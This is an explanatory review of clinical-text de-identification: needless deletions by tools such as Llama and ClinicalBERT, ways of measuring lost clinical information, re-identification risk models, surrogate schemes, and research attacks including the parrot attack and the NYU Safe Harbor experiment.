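ClinicalBERT made about 134 needless deletions per letter and Llama about 12. Much of this gap arose because ClinicalBERT was trained on the i2b2 notes to remove the names of doctors and hospitals, and the study's answer key counted every such removal as an error. When the team rescored 100 letters with clinicians' and clinics' details counted as identifiers, ClinicalBERT's precision rose to 49%, and Llama found only 81% of the identifiers.

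### What the deleted words were

For three tools on each collection, the team drew a random sample of 500 needless deletions. A computer scientist and a physician decided which of them had changed clinically relevant information. Physicians then graded each of those as high severity if the loss could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and low severity otherwise.

One example is "stop" in "stop smoking", since deleting it reverses the advice. Others are a drug's dose or part of its name, as when "ferric maltol", an iron medicine, becomes "maltol". In the invented note about Ruth Huntington, a tool that deleted "Huntington" before "disease" would remove an inherited illness from the family history. Deleting "daughter" would remove the only sign that she has a relative nearby to help her.

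For the letters, the team sampled needless deletions made by a version of Deidentify adapted to Canadian identifiers, and by ClinicalBERT combined with Presidio. The last column of the table below gives a per-note estimate, calculated by scaling each sample up to all of the tool's needless deletions and dividing by the number of notes.

| Notes | Tool | Needlessly deleted | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High severity, of 500 | High-severity losses per note |
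|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 89 | 67 | 1.6 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT and Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Letters | Deidentify | 18,485 | 22 | 15 | 2.7 |
| MIMIC | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 252 | 195 | 9.8 |
| MIMIC | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 218 | 3.6 |
| MIMIC | Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 387 | 12.1 |

Physicians graded 68% to 87% of the clinically relevant needless deletions as high severity. High-severity losses made up 2% to 77% of all needless deletions. Aghakasiri and colleagues write that 70–80% of needless deletions caused changes that physicians considered serious, but that range roughly describes only the clinically relevant ones.

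They also single out Llama for the most clinically relevant deletions on the letters, 89 out of 500. But Llama made so few needless deletions there that it probably did the least damage overall, with an estimated 320 or so high-severity losses compared with about 590 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. The second figure is based on only ten cases and could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,100, so it is not certain that Llama's is lower.

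Most of the harmless deletions on the letters were details of clinicians and clinics, which made up 328 of the 500 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. Llama's sample also contained 23 real patient identifiers that the human markers had missed. This scales up to about 110 identifiers, more than the 66 that Llama missed according to the answer key.

### The price of an extra deletion

These severity grades make it possible to refine the cost-based threshold, which needs a single cost for a needless deletion. Suppose a hospital considers one missed identifier as bad as k high-severity losses and regards all other needless deletions as free. If a share s of needless deletions is of high severity, catching one more identifier justifies up to

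k / s

needless deletions. With k = 10, the limit is 500 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio on the letters, 75 for Llama on the letters, 26 for Llama on the summaries and 13 for Deidentify on the summaries. The tagger in DeidSharp made about 27 needless deletions for each additional identifier it caught in nursing notes. That would be well within the limit of 500 but twice the limit of 13. Over-redaction is therefore cheap only if most of the deleted words are unimportant, and a hospital can find that out by having a clinician read a few hundred of them.

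When tools had to remove the whole identifying word, Llama missed about 8,200 fewer words in the summaries than ClinicalBERT but caused about 13,000 more high-severity losses, or roughly 1.6 for each additional identifying word it caught. By the same calculation, a hospital that considers a miss worse than two such losses should prefer Llama.

There is a good argument that even the high-severity losses do little harm. The physicians graded each deletion by its possible effect on the patient's care, but the deletions affect only the researcher's copy, and the treating physician still has the original record. A few random gaps in thousands of notes may hardly change a study's results.

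But many of these gaps are systematic, because de-identification tools repeatedly delete the names of diseases, fractures and devices that are named after people. A researcher who counted patients with Huntington disease in notes cleaned this way would find too few, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

A tool with low precision can still remove little clinical information if it deletes very little overall. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* describes a BERT tagger that removes people's names from British reports of suspected side effects. Its precision was only 55%, but it left 97% of the 5,042 test reports unchanged because few contained anything resembling a name. An expert reviewed the 156 reports with needless deletions and judged that about a fifth of them, or about one in 160 of all test reports, had lost relevant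 information.

The tagger removed every name from 58 of the 71 reports that contained names, so it damaged roughly one report for every two it cleaned. The expert thought three of the 13 reports with leaks could be used to identify a patient. In one of the paper's examples, deleting "Johnson" from "Stevens-Johnson syndrome", a severe reaction to drugs, would obscure the side effect being reported.

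### Comparing diagnosis codes

Having physicians read deletions is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it. Pissarra, Curioso and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Clinical Text Anonymization*, used a BioBERT model trained to predict which categories of diagnosis code apply to a note. The codes come from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases. The model reads the note before and after de-identification, and each category to which it gives a probability above 0.05 counts as present. The score is

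shared categories / (shared categories + categories present in only one version).

If the model predicts four categories for the original note and loses one after de-identification, the score is 3/4, or 75%. If it also predicts a new, wrong category, the score is 3/5, or 60%. (Pissarra and colleagues proposed a second version that compares the ranking of the categories and needs no threshold.)

In Pissarra and colleagues' tests on MIMIC notes, a method that replaces every word with a similar one scored 19.1%, while the other tools averaged 72.6%. The measure can therefore detect when a note has been almost entirely destroyed. But 72.6% is low for tools that leave most of the clinical text unchanged, and part of the drop may come from the code-predicting model. Pissarra and colleagues acknowledge that the model had not been trained on de-identified text and that small departures from a note's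 usual form can distort its predictions.

Aghakasiri and colleagues' more basic objection was that a deletion can matter to a physician without changing any diagnosis code. A patient's history, test results, family status and employment can affect treatment, but losing them usually leaves the predicted codes unchanged.

To check this, the team compared the scores of ten letters and ten summaries with human judgements of which sentences had lost or changed clinical information. If the measure worked, notes with a larger share of unchanged sentences would score higher. The correlation was −0.34 for the letters and 0.04 for the summaries, so the scores gave almost no indication of how much clinical information a note had lost.

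### Asking a model what changed

The team's replacement is called Clinical Information Retention Evaluation, or CIRE. It works in four steps:

1. A program lines up the original and de-identified notes word by word.
2. It cuts both into matching passages of 20 words.
3. Llama 3.3 reads each pair and answers yes or no to whether clinically meaningful information has changed. The prompt tells it to ignore lost names, addresses and most dates, but to count a lost age or year of birth.
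4. The score is the share of passages that did not change.

The team divided the text into fixed lengths because the text-recognition software had scrambled the punctuation. Of 300 sentences that a program had identified, only 159 were real sentences.

CIRE agreed with the human judgements much better than the diagnosis codes did, with a correlation of 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the summaries. For the summaries that Llama had cleaned, the correlation was only 0.33, which with ten notes is compatible with no relationship.

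The team also reported how often CIRE was right about individual passages. For each tool, there were about 400 passages from letters and 550 from summaries. The team had used those letters to refine the prompt.

| Notes | Tool | Changed passages, by human count | Found by CIRE | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT and Presidio | 26 | 14 | 2 |
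| Letters | Deidentify | 42 | 24 | 4 |
| MIMIC | Llama 3.3 | 10 | 8 | 64 |
| MIMIC | ClinicalBERT | 37 | 32 | 22 |
| MIMIC | Deidentify | 59 | 36 | 13 |

CIRE missed between 29% and 46% of the changed passages in the letters, so it would understate the damage there. In the summaries that Llama had cleaned, 64 of CIRE's 72 alarms were false. It flagged 13% of those passages when about 2% had changed, so it would exaggerate the damage.

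The human count for Llama on the summaries is also surprisingly low, at about one changed passage per summary. Extrapolating from the sample of 500 deletions gives about 13 clinically relevant words lost per summary. Both figures could be right if Llama dropped long stretches of a few summaries and little from the rest, which can happen when a model rewrites whole notes. A check of ten summaries could easily miss the few with large losses.

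Llama also evaluates its own output in this test. The team repeated the evaluation with three other models and reported that the ranking of the tools stayed the same. This holds for the two Qwen models, which, like Llama 3.3, ranked ClinicalBERT with Presidio first on the letters, but Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest evaluator, ranked it last.

Zambare and colleagues, from the same group, later used CIRE to compare 14 tools on MIMIC summaries. The fine-tuned BERT scored 0.99, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.98 despite far lower precision, and Presidio scored 0.89. The team saw no meaningful difference between the kinds of model, but a score close to 1 can still involve real losses. An average MIMIC summary in the earlier study had about 1,500 words, or 76 passages, so a score of 0.98 would mean one or two altered passages per summary. CIRE's errors are at least as large as the gap between 0.98 and 0.99,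 so the comparison cannot show whether Llama's extra deletions mattered.

### What later users of the notes lose

A more direct test is to use the de-identified notes for a task. Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022) did this with five language-processing tasks on clinical text in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* and found that stronger anonymisation significantly reduced performance.

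More recent results are mixed. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, used several tools to remove identifiers from 102 intensive-care notes, trained a small model on each tool's output, and tested it on the original notes. The model had to tell drugs from disorders and recognise when a drug had caused a disorder. The table gives the F1 scores.

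| Training notes | Drugs and disorders | Drug side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Cleaned by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Cleaned by a general-purpose tagger | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The language models deleted a great deal of ordinary text. GPT-4o, which leaked the fewest identifiers, still missed 310 of 879 and made 4,848 needless deletions in about 107,000 words. Miranda and colleagues still found its notes nearly as useful for training as those of the best model. A model can learn what a drug name looks like from the examples that remain, so this test is little affected by losses that would matter to someone studying a particular patient. The score of 0.97 is higher than the baseline, but deletions are unlikely to improve the notes, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

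Lost information matters more when the task is to look up facts about individual patients. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to find pregnant women with unstable housing in the records of Providence, a US hospital group. They ran it on the original text of 539 notes and on two de-identified versions, one of which kept the real dates. The table gives the results for current housing instability, which human reviewers had found in 223 notes.

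| Version of the notes | Recall | Precision | Notes found, of 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.906 | 0.831 | 202 |
| De-identified, real dates kept | 0.834 | 0.849 | 186 |
| De-identified, dates shifted or masked | 0.812 | 0.862 | 181 |

After de-identification, GPT-4 missed about 21 of the 202 notes it had found in the originals. Keeping the real dates restored only about five of them, so most of the loss came from other changes. The software had replaced some of the cities and counties where patients lived with the names of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail. GPT-4 then sometimes classed a housed patient as unstably housed, or failed to identify the note as being about housing. Shifted dates also made some past housing instability look current. Ralevski and colleagues attribute the small rise in precision to GPT-4's varying answers from run to run, and this variation could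 also explain part of the fall in recall.

Unlike in Alberta, the software here was mostly removing what it was supposed to remove, so better precision would not prevent these losses. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, an older review, lists other information that disappears even when a tool works perfectly, such as the season in which a disease occurs. Even deid's method of shifting dates may not preserve the season.

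The expert who reviewed the British side-effect reports could usually tell that something important was missing before seeing the deleted words, but replacing a home town with a jail leaves no gap in the text for a reader to notice.

Hospitals can reduce some of the damage by giving each name or place its own consistent label, such as "LOC-1" for every mention of London. In the note about Ruth Huntington, separate labels would let a reader distinguish the patient from her daughter. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five older models on 11 general benchmarks, none of them made of patient notes. In a comparison on three of the benchmarks, one of the models did significantly better with consistent labels than when a single marker replaced every name and place. Even with consistent labels, scores on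 a test that required finding facts in supplied documents fell by 22 to 47 points, and warning the model that the text was anonymised did not help.

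## Measuring what a missed identifier exposes

Recall measures the share of identifiers a tool finds, but hospitals release whole notes, and one missed name can expose a patient even if the tool removed everything else. Researchers therefore also count the notes that still contain an identifier and test whether an attacker could spot it.

### From missed identifiers to leaking notes

Burkin's discharge summaries contained an average of 59 identifiers each. If a tool finds 99% of identifiers and its misses are independent, the chance that it cleans a summary completely is

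0.99^59 ≈ 0.55,

so about 45% of the summaries would still contain at least one identifier. Bringing that share down to 5% would take a recall of 99.91%, or one miss in about 1,150 identifiers.

The same recall leaves fewer leaks in short reports. With five identifiers per report, about 5% of reports would leak at least one. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) counted only items that identify a patient by themselves, such as names and record numbers. They found an average of 356 per discharge summary at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and about seven per summary in MIMIC. A tool that missed one such item in a thousand would leave at least one in about 30% of summaries with 356 items and in fewer than 1% of summaries with seven.

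In practice, misses are rarely independent. With 59 identifiers per summary, a recall of 99% means an average of 0.59 misses per summary, however the misses fall. The share of summaries that leak is therefore

0.59 / (average number of misses in a leaking summary).

At 99% recall, the share of summaries that still contain an identifier could be anywhere from 1% to 59%. It would be 1% if the tool failed completely on one summary in a hundred and made no mistakes in the rest, and 59% if every miss fell in a different summary.

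Misses cluster, partly because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will often miss it every time it appears, and partly because long notes offer more chances for a miss than short ones. In Houston, DeepSeek found 98.3% of identifiers in notes with 53 each. If the misses had been independent, about 40% of the notes would have had none, but about 60% did. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, describe a tagger for Dutch medical reports with a recall of 98.5%. If its misses had been independent, about 7% of their 980 internal test reports would have leaked an identifier, but 50 (5.1%) did. Clustering exposes fewer patients but makes each exposure worse, since a name that appears six times is easier to notice than a name that appears once.

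### Turning recall into a risk

*A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to estimate the chance that someone could identify the patient from a de-identified document. It treats direct identifiers, such as names, telephone numbers and record numbers, separately from quasi-identifiers, such as dates, towns and hospital names.

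For direct identifiers, they assume that a single leak is enough to identify the patient. A document counts as protected only if the tool catches every instance, and they call the share of protected documents all-or-nothing recall. In their example, patient surnames appear 250 times across 100 documents. The tool catches 230 of these, for an ordinary recall of 92%. It catches every surname in 80 documents and misses the only one in each of the other 20. All-or-nothing recall is therefore 80%, and the risk per document is 20%, not the 8% one might infer from ordinary recall.

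The gap between the share of identifiers found and the share of documents with every identifier found can be much larger on real notes. When Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based tool on the i2b2 2006 corpus, it found 80% of the direct identifiers but caught all of them in only 19% of the documents.

To combine several types of direct identifier, let w be the share of documents that contain a given type and r the all-or-nothing recall for it. The chance that a document leaks at least one direct identifier is

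1 − Π(1 − w(1 − r)),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the types together. Suppose that every note contains the patient's name and the tool catches all instances in 95% of notes. Suppose also that 30% of notes contain a telephone number and the tool cleans 90% of those. The risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%.

Scaiano and colleagues assume that at least two quasi-identifiers must leak from the same document for a patient to be re-identified. They cite evidence that date of birth and postcode together single out almost everyone in Canada and the Netherlands, and about 63% of people in the United States. If r is the recall on quasi-identifiers and each value appears m times in a document, a value leaks with probability 1 − r^m. The binomial distribution gives the chance that two or more of the document's values leak. With a recall of 95% and eight different values that each appear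 twice, that chance is about 18%. On the i2b2 notes, the formula predicted that 47% of documents would leak at least two quasi-identifiers, but the measured share was 37%. The formula treats repeated mentions as independent, which probably explains the overestimate.

Two further factors lower the estimate. If the hospital replaces identifiers with surrogates, an attacker may not recognise a leaked identifier as real, so Scaiano and colleagues multiply the chance of a leak by h, the probability that the attacker recognises it, which they set at 0.1. Without limits on h, a terrible tool with an all-or-nothing recall of 40% on a name that every document contains would look safe, with a risk of only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. They therefore apply h only where recall is at least 90% for direct identifiers and 70% for quasi-identifiers. For data that will not be public, they also multiply by the chance that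 the recipient attempts an attack, which they judge from the recipient's security, contract and motives.

Scaiano and colleagues tried the method on 120 documents from the University of Michigan Medical School. A rule-based tool missed 2.4% of the direct identifiers and 12.4% of the quasi-identifiers. They estimated the risk of re-identification per document at 0.74% from direct identifiers and 0.22% from quasi-identifiers, and judged both acceptable. Their limit for quasi-identifiers was 20%, based on an old rule that a cell in a published table should cover at least five people. For direct identifiers, they compared the result with the risk from a tool with 95% all-or-nothing recall, measured on 220 documents.

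These low figures depend heavily on h. If h were 0.1 for every direct identifier, a risk of 0.74% would mean that at least 7% of the documents leaked one. For quasi-identifiers, the attacker has to recognise two leaks, so an h of 0.1 cuts the risk almost a hundredfold. Four of the eight authors had a financial interest in Privacy Analytics, a company that develops de-identification software.

Ford and colleagues think part of a name or a date of birth is unlikely to be enough to identify someone, so the assumption about direct identifiers probably overstates the risk. The method also assumes that a document with no missed identifiers has no risk. This understates the risk because the remaining text can still point to the patient, as a New York University experiment covered in the next section found.

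### Hiding in plain sight

The value of 0.1 for h comes from a pilot test by Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*. Suppose a tool cleans the invented note about Ruth Huntington but misses her daughter's name. If the tool leaves blanks, the result is:

> XXX, aged XXX, came in from XXX on XXX after a fall. Her daughter Joan Pell will collect her.

Any reader can see which name the tool missed. If the tool fills in surrogates instead, the result might be:

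> Alice Warren, aged 91, came in from Milbrook on 2 April after a fall. Her daughter Joan Pell will collect her.

Nothing in this version marks "Joan Pell" as the only real name.

Carrell and colleagues gave three readers 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes in which surrogates had replaced the identifiers found by an automatic tagger. The readers failed to recognise about 90% of the identifiers the tagger had missed. If that held for a tagger with a recall of 94%, readers would recognise only 0.6% of all identifiers as real, an effective recall of 99.4%.

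Malin (2014), in *Enabling Oncology Research Through De-identification*, presented a less reassuring breakdown for the oncology notes. The team had deliberately weakened the tagger, which left 47 of 323 HIPAA identifiers in the text. One reader found none of the 47. The other found six, including four of the six patients' names that had leaked. That reader made 12 guesses about patients' names, so a third were right. The average of 90% is therefore misleading about how well surrogates hid the most dangerous identifiers, although six names are too few for a firm estimate.

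Surrogates also fail when there are too few of them. The tagger missed both telephone numbers and all three record numbers in these notes, so an attacker who assumed that any such number was real would be right.

### Readers and machines on the attack

Later tests gave the attackers more time or better tools. In one, researchers used a typical tagger to find identifiers in notes from two health systems and replaced them with surrogates, then asked four readers to search 200 of the notes aggressively for real identifiers. The two readers who worked at the institution the notes came from found 32% of the leaks, while the two outsiders found 22%. The readers found 23% of the leaked patient names, and 57% of their guesses about patient names were right.

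An attack by machine did better. The attacker received 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, with surrogates in place, and proceeded as follows:

1. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, without knowing which items were real.
2. The attacker trained a tagger on those marks, imitating the hospital's own method.
3. The attacker ran the new tagger on the remaining notes.
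4. By hand, the attacker looked for identifiers that the new tagger had missed, and guessed that these were real.

Researchers call this a parrot attack. It works because similar taggers make similar mistakes, so a name that the attacker's tagger misses is probably one that the hospital's tagger missed too. The attacker found 211 of the 310 leaked identifiers and wrongly flagged 191 surrogates as real.

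The table compares these tests with a newer one, on the Dutch reports.

| Attacker | Leaked identifiers found | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, first reader of oncology notes | 0 of 47 | 0 of 7 |
| Pilot, second reader of oncology notes | 6 of 47 (13%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Four readers, average | 27% | 37% |
| Parrot attack | 211 of 310 (68%) | 211 of 402 (52%) |
| Five Dutch readers, each | 0 to 3 of 21 (0–14%) | 0–8% |

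Replacing h in the Michigan estimate with the parrot attack's 68% would raise the direct-identifier risk from 0.74% to about 5% and the quasi-identifier risk from 0.22% to as much as 10%.

For the Dutch test, Builtjes and colleagues gave five readers 100 reports with surrogates. Half of the reports contained a missed identifier, but one of the researchers had first set aside 32 of these 50 because only an unrecognisable fragment was left, such as one digit of a date. The other 18 contained 21 missed identifiers among 1,039 surrogates. Together the readers found five of the 21, including part of a surname and a first name that appeared twice, and none did significantly better than chance. But with only 21 to find, the best reader's true detection rate could be as high as 36%. Builtjes and colleagues did not try an automated attack, so their conclusion that the system gives strong practical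 protection applies only to human readers who have nothing but the reports.

Other evidence suggests that different tools tend to miss the same identifiers. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detectors on 1,750 documents in seven languages, before and after a commercial program from their employer, Custodian Labs, replaced identifiers with surrogates. In the original documents, the detectors found 75.9% of the identifiers that the program replaced but only 59.3% of those it left in place. For dates, the shares were 83.5% and 43.0%. An attacker who runs an ordinary detector on the processed documents can therefore expect the identifiers it misses to be real more often than those it finds.

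That study mainly tested whether detectors find surrogates as easily as real identifiers, because surrogates that are easier or harder to detect would not hide the real identifiers left in the text. After replacement, the detectors found 74.7% of the same items, a fall of 1.2 percentage points. That is encouraging, but an attacker could still combine such a detector with a model trained specifically to tell surrogates from real identifiers, which Bao and colleagues did not test. The program also replaced only 52% of the identifiers in a set of Spanish case reports, so an attacker who guessed that an identifier there was real would often be right.

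### One surrogate or many

Most programs replace every mention of a patient's name with the same surrogate. Osborne and colleagues point out that this can reveal a name the program missed once. If "Sara" appears five times in a note and "Sandy" once, a reader can guess that "Sandy" is the real name. Giving each mention a different surrogate removes that clue, but a real name that the program missed twice would then stand out as the only one repeated.

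Their solution is to give each mention either the previous surrogate or a new one, at random with equal chances. The note might then read "Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria". Because "Maria" appears three times, a real name could also appear up to three times without being the most frequent. In simulations on the Alabama notes with a miss rate of 0.1%, the share of documents that leaked fell from 27.1% with one consistent surrogate to 0.1% with the random scheme.

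In the simulations, a name counts as hidden if it appears no more often than the most repeated surrogate. The simulations leave out attackers who use the surrounding words, as in the parrot attack. Osborne and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, but they cite a separate test on 400 real discharge summaries in which name leakage averaged 3.8% with this scheme and 13.1% with a new surrogate for every mention.

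But names that change make it harder for readers to tell a patient from the relatives in the same note. A model that Osborne and colleagues had trained for the task could still tell whether a condition belonged to the patient or to someone else, but an older rule-based program did slightly worse.

### The Erlangen measurements

Most studies measure detection, usefulness and re-identification on different texts, so a hospital can't tell how much usefulness it would lose in exchange for extra protection. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on the same documents. The team used 400 German discharge letters from a cardiology collection, along with court judgments, e-mails, and news and other texts. They tested 15 detectors, including a set of rules, several taggers and eight language models. For each document, they compared the original text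 with two cleaned versions, one that replaced identifiers with consistent surrogates and one that replaced them with labels such as [PERSON].

The team recommends replacing anything that any of 13 detectors flags. It left out two language models that were very slow and added nothing. On the German letters, this combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of people but replaced about 13% of the harmless words, or well over 200 per letter. The best combination of three detectors replaced 3.3% of the harmless words and found 99.2% of the identifying words that the team wanted to remove.

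One letter in 400 still named a person, but 9.5% of the letters, concerning 13.3% of the patients, contained an identifier of some type. These figures exclude dates, which the team deliberately left in, although they made up 85% of the marked identifying words. A letter with its dates intact is not de-identified under Safe Harbor, and the team acknowledges that a real release would need to shift the dates.

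The names may also have been easier to find than real ones, because the collection had already been de-identified and the team inserted invented identifiers to look for. Burkin's discharge summaries have the same weakness.

To test whether cleaning made the letters less useful, the team ran existing programs on them before and after. Medication extraction scored an F1 of 0.371 on the original text. The score hardly changed when the team replaced only what at least eight of the 15 detectors had flagged, and fell by 0.020 when they replaced everything that any detector had flagged. This program is a poor test of further damage because it already misses so much in the original text. Sorting passages into sections of the letter scored 0.749 on the original text, and fell by 0.072 with surrogates and 0.038 with labels.

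Maier and colleagues then tried three attacks:

- **Frequency matching** pairs the most common surrogates with the most common real names. With a public list of names, it identified nobody in any of the four collections. Its only correct names were ones the detectors had missed.
- **Linkage** compares the words around a name in one document with the words around names in others. On the e-mails, it ranked the right person first for 72% of queries in the original text and for 0.9% after replacement. Training the attack on examples raised this to 3.9%, against 0.03% for guessing.
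- **Choosing from a shortlist** gives a language model a passage and ten candidate names. On the court judgments, it chose correctly 99.5% of the time in the original text, 34% with labels and 11% with surrogates, where guessing gives 10%.

Labels and surrogates probably gave different results in the shortlist attack because the model has memorized public court judgments and a false name misleads it. An attacker could remove the extra protection of surrogates by replacing each one with a label, so 34% is the better estimate of the risk. On the German letters, which are not public, the model did no better than guessing with either labels or surrogates.

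Linkage also failed on the German letters, but this is weak evidence that the protection works, because linkage ranked the right person first for only 2.7% of queries even in the unmodified text. More than half of the people appear in only one letter, so there is no second letter to link, and discharge letters describe everyone in much the same words. A hospital that releases years of notes on the same patients would give an attacker much more text to link.

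In the e-mails, requiring two detectors to agree before replacing anything lowered recall on people's names from 99.1% to 83.1%. This raised the number of names left in the text from 152 to 1,816 and the rate of successful linkage from 0.9% to 5.1%. The team had expected better detection to help frequency matching by providing more surrogates to count, but frequency matching identified nobody at any level of recall.

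In an essay about the study, Maier (2026) concludes that hospitals should spend on recall and not on cleverer replacement. Osborne and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a better replacement scheme can protect patients more than cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1%. They disagree partly because they count leaks differently. In their simulations, Osborne and colleagues count a missed name as safe if it blends in with the surrogates, while the Erlangen team counts every name left in the text as exposed. Blending in protects against a stranger who doesn't know which name to look for. Someone who knows Joan Pell and searches the notes for her name will find it whatever the surrogates look like, though they can't be sure that it isn't a surrogate itself.

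## The New York University re-identification experiment

The attacks in the previous section mostly relied on identifiers that a tool had missed. In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University (NYU) argue that a note stays linked to its patient even after a tool has removed everything on the Safe Harbor list. They predicted facts about patients from cleaned notes and calculated how often those facts would lead an attacker to the right person.

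### What remains in a clean note

The paper's argument starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. A patient's identity, which includes address and occupation, has arrows to three kinds of information: sensitive details such as date of birth and ZIP code, medical information, and everything else, such as hobbies. All three affect the note. De-identification removes only the arrow from the sensitive details to the note. The other two kinds of information stay, and because they depend on the same identity, they can still be used to infer something about the deleted details.

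In the team's example, a note describes a pregnant patient who loves dressage, a form of competitive riding. Even without a date of birth or ZIP code, a reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. With the identifiers removed, the note about Ruth Huntington would still mention a fall in 2024, a daughter and a family history of a rare disease, which might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her.

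*Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025), a Scottish study, sorts such details in clinical text into six groups: unusual diseases or events, social circumstances, places and organisations, mental health, police, and crime. When one appeared, others often appeared in later reports.

The graph shows that some information about identity survives, but an arrow can stand for a strong or very weak link. Jiang and colleagues conclude that perfect de-identification is technically impossible. That is true if "perfect" means no risk at all, but US law allows a small risk, so the argument depends on how large the remaining risk is.

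### Predicting six facts

The team collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system, and used Philter to remove identifiers from the notes. They trained a separate BERT model to predict each of six attributes from the resulting text. They used 80% of the patients for training, 10% for testing, and the rest to choose between versions of the models.

| Attribute | Possible values | On the Safe Harbor list? |
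|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | No |
| Home | Five boroughs of New York, or elsewhere | Yes |
| Year of the note | 2012 to 2021 | No |
| Month of the note | 12 | Yes |
| Income of the ZIP code area | Above or below the median | No |
| Insurance | Public or private | No |

The models beat chance on all six attributes, even with only 1,000 training notes. They predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, which is unsurprising because pronouns such as "she" reveal it. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove only two of the six attributes, the borough and the month.

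Jiang and colleagues chose the attributes to approximate sex, date of birth and ZIP code, which together single out most Americans. The month and year of a note are a poor substitute for a date of birth because they only show when the visit took place. A hospital or an insurer has a record of who had an appointment in March 2019, but a voter list does not.

### What the borough scores measure

To compare the sources of leakage, the team trained models to predict a patient's borough from different versions of the notes. The team scored each model by AUC, roughly the percent chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen resident of a borough than to someone who lives elsewhere. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

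| Text given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Note cleaned by Philter | 78.35 |
| Original note | 82.78 |

Cleaning lowered the score by only 4.43 points, but this does not support the team's conclusion that the vast majority of re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. The score measures how well a model guesses a borough, whereas an original note usually contains a name or record number that identifies the patient outright. A score of 82.78 is also low for notes that still contain their addresses. Most of the notes probably did not mention where the patient lived, which would leave Philter few addresses to remove.

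Predicting from diagnosis alone is only slightly better than guessing, so most of the signal in the cleaned notes came from something else. The team attributes it to non-medical details. Some of it could come from identifiers that Philter missed, which the team did not measure. On Burkin's discharge summaries, Philter left about a sixth of the identifying characters in the text, and part of a clinic's name could be enough to indicate a borough. NYU Langone also has three locations, so a model may have learned the standard phrases that each one uses. A hospital could remove the missed identifiers with a better tool and delete the standard phrases, but it could not remove the link between diagnosis and borough without removing the diagnoses.

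### One patient in 294

In the attack, the team used the predictions to filter a database of patients, keeping everyone who matched, and assumed that the attacker would pick one of them at random. An attacker can accept only the most likely value of each attribute or the two or three most likely. Accepting more values makes the group more likely to include the right patient but also makes it larger. If the group has a 10% chance of including the patient and has 30 members, the chance of picking the right person is 0.1/30, or 0.33%.

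The team tried every combination of settings. The best gave a 0.34% probability of re-identifying a patient, or one in 294. An attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common value of each attribute had at best a 0.0091% chance, about 37 times lower.

The second figure is a clue to the size of the database. Suppose it has N patients and the attacker's guess, made without reading the note, selects a share g of them. The patient is in that group with probability g, and the group has gN members, so the chance of picking the right person is

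g × 1/(gN) = 1/N.

A chance of 0.0091% corresponds to about 11,000 patients. That is fairly close to the 17,000 or so in the test set and far from the full 170,283, so the attacker's database probably contained only the test patients. (The team multiplied the success rates for the six attributes as if they were independent, which may explain why the match is not exact.)

The size of the database matters because the same predictions match more patients in a larger one. If the database included all 170,283 patients, each group of matching patients would be about ten times as large, and the probability of re-identification would fall to about 0.03%.

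This undermines the team's extrapolations. They apply 0.34% to a collection the size of MIMIC-IV and get about 170 exposed patients, then to 278 million urban Americans and get more than 800,000 (the exact product is about 945,000). But if the probability falls in proportion to the size of the database, the expected number of correct guesses stays at about 58. To identify 945,000 people, an attacker would need to divide the population into about 16,000 lists of 17,000 people and know which list each note belonged to. Someone with a hospital's own patient list could do this for that hospital, but a stranger with a national database could not.

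An attacker who made one guess for each of the 17,000 test patients would be right about 58 times, but would have no way to tell which guesses were correct. The risk also varies with how many patients match the same set of correct predictions, from full exposure for a patient who is the only match to almost none for one who shares them with 500 others. A hospital would therefore want to know how many patients match the predictions for each note, and *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a shortlist with a statistical guarantee that it includes the patient.

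### Where the attacker is too strong and too weak

Jiang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound, because a real attacker could use social media to narrow the group instead of picking at random. But other assumptions make the attack easier. The attacker has a complete database that records the month of each visit and the type of insurance, and thousands of NYU notes de-identified by the same program, with the correct answers attached. The team acknowledges that the complete database and the training data help the attacker, but replies that criminals can get ample data from voter lists and data breaches. Voter lists contain no clinical notes, though, and a thief who has the identified notes already knows those patients' private information. The 0.34% estimate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the risk in practice.

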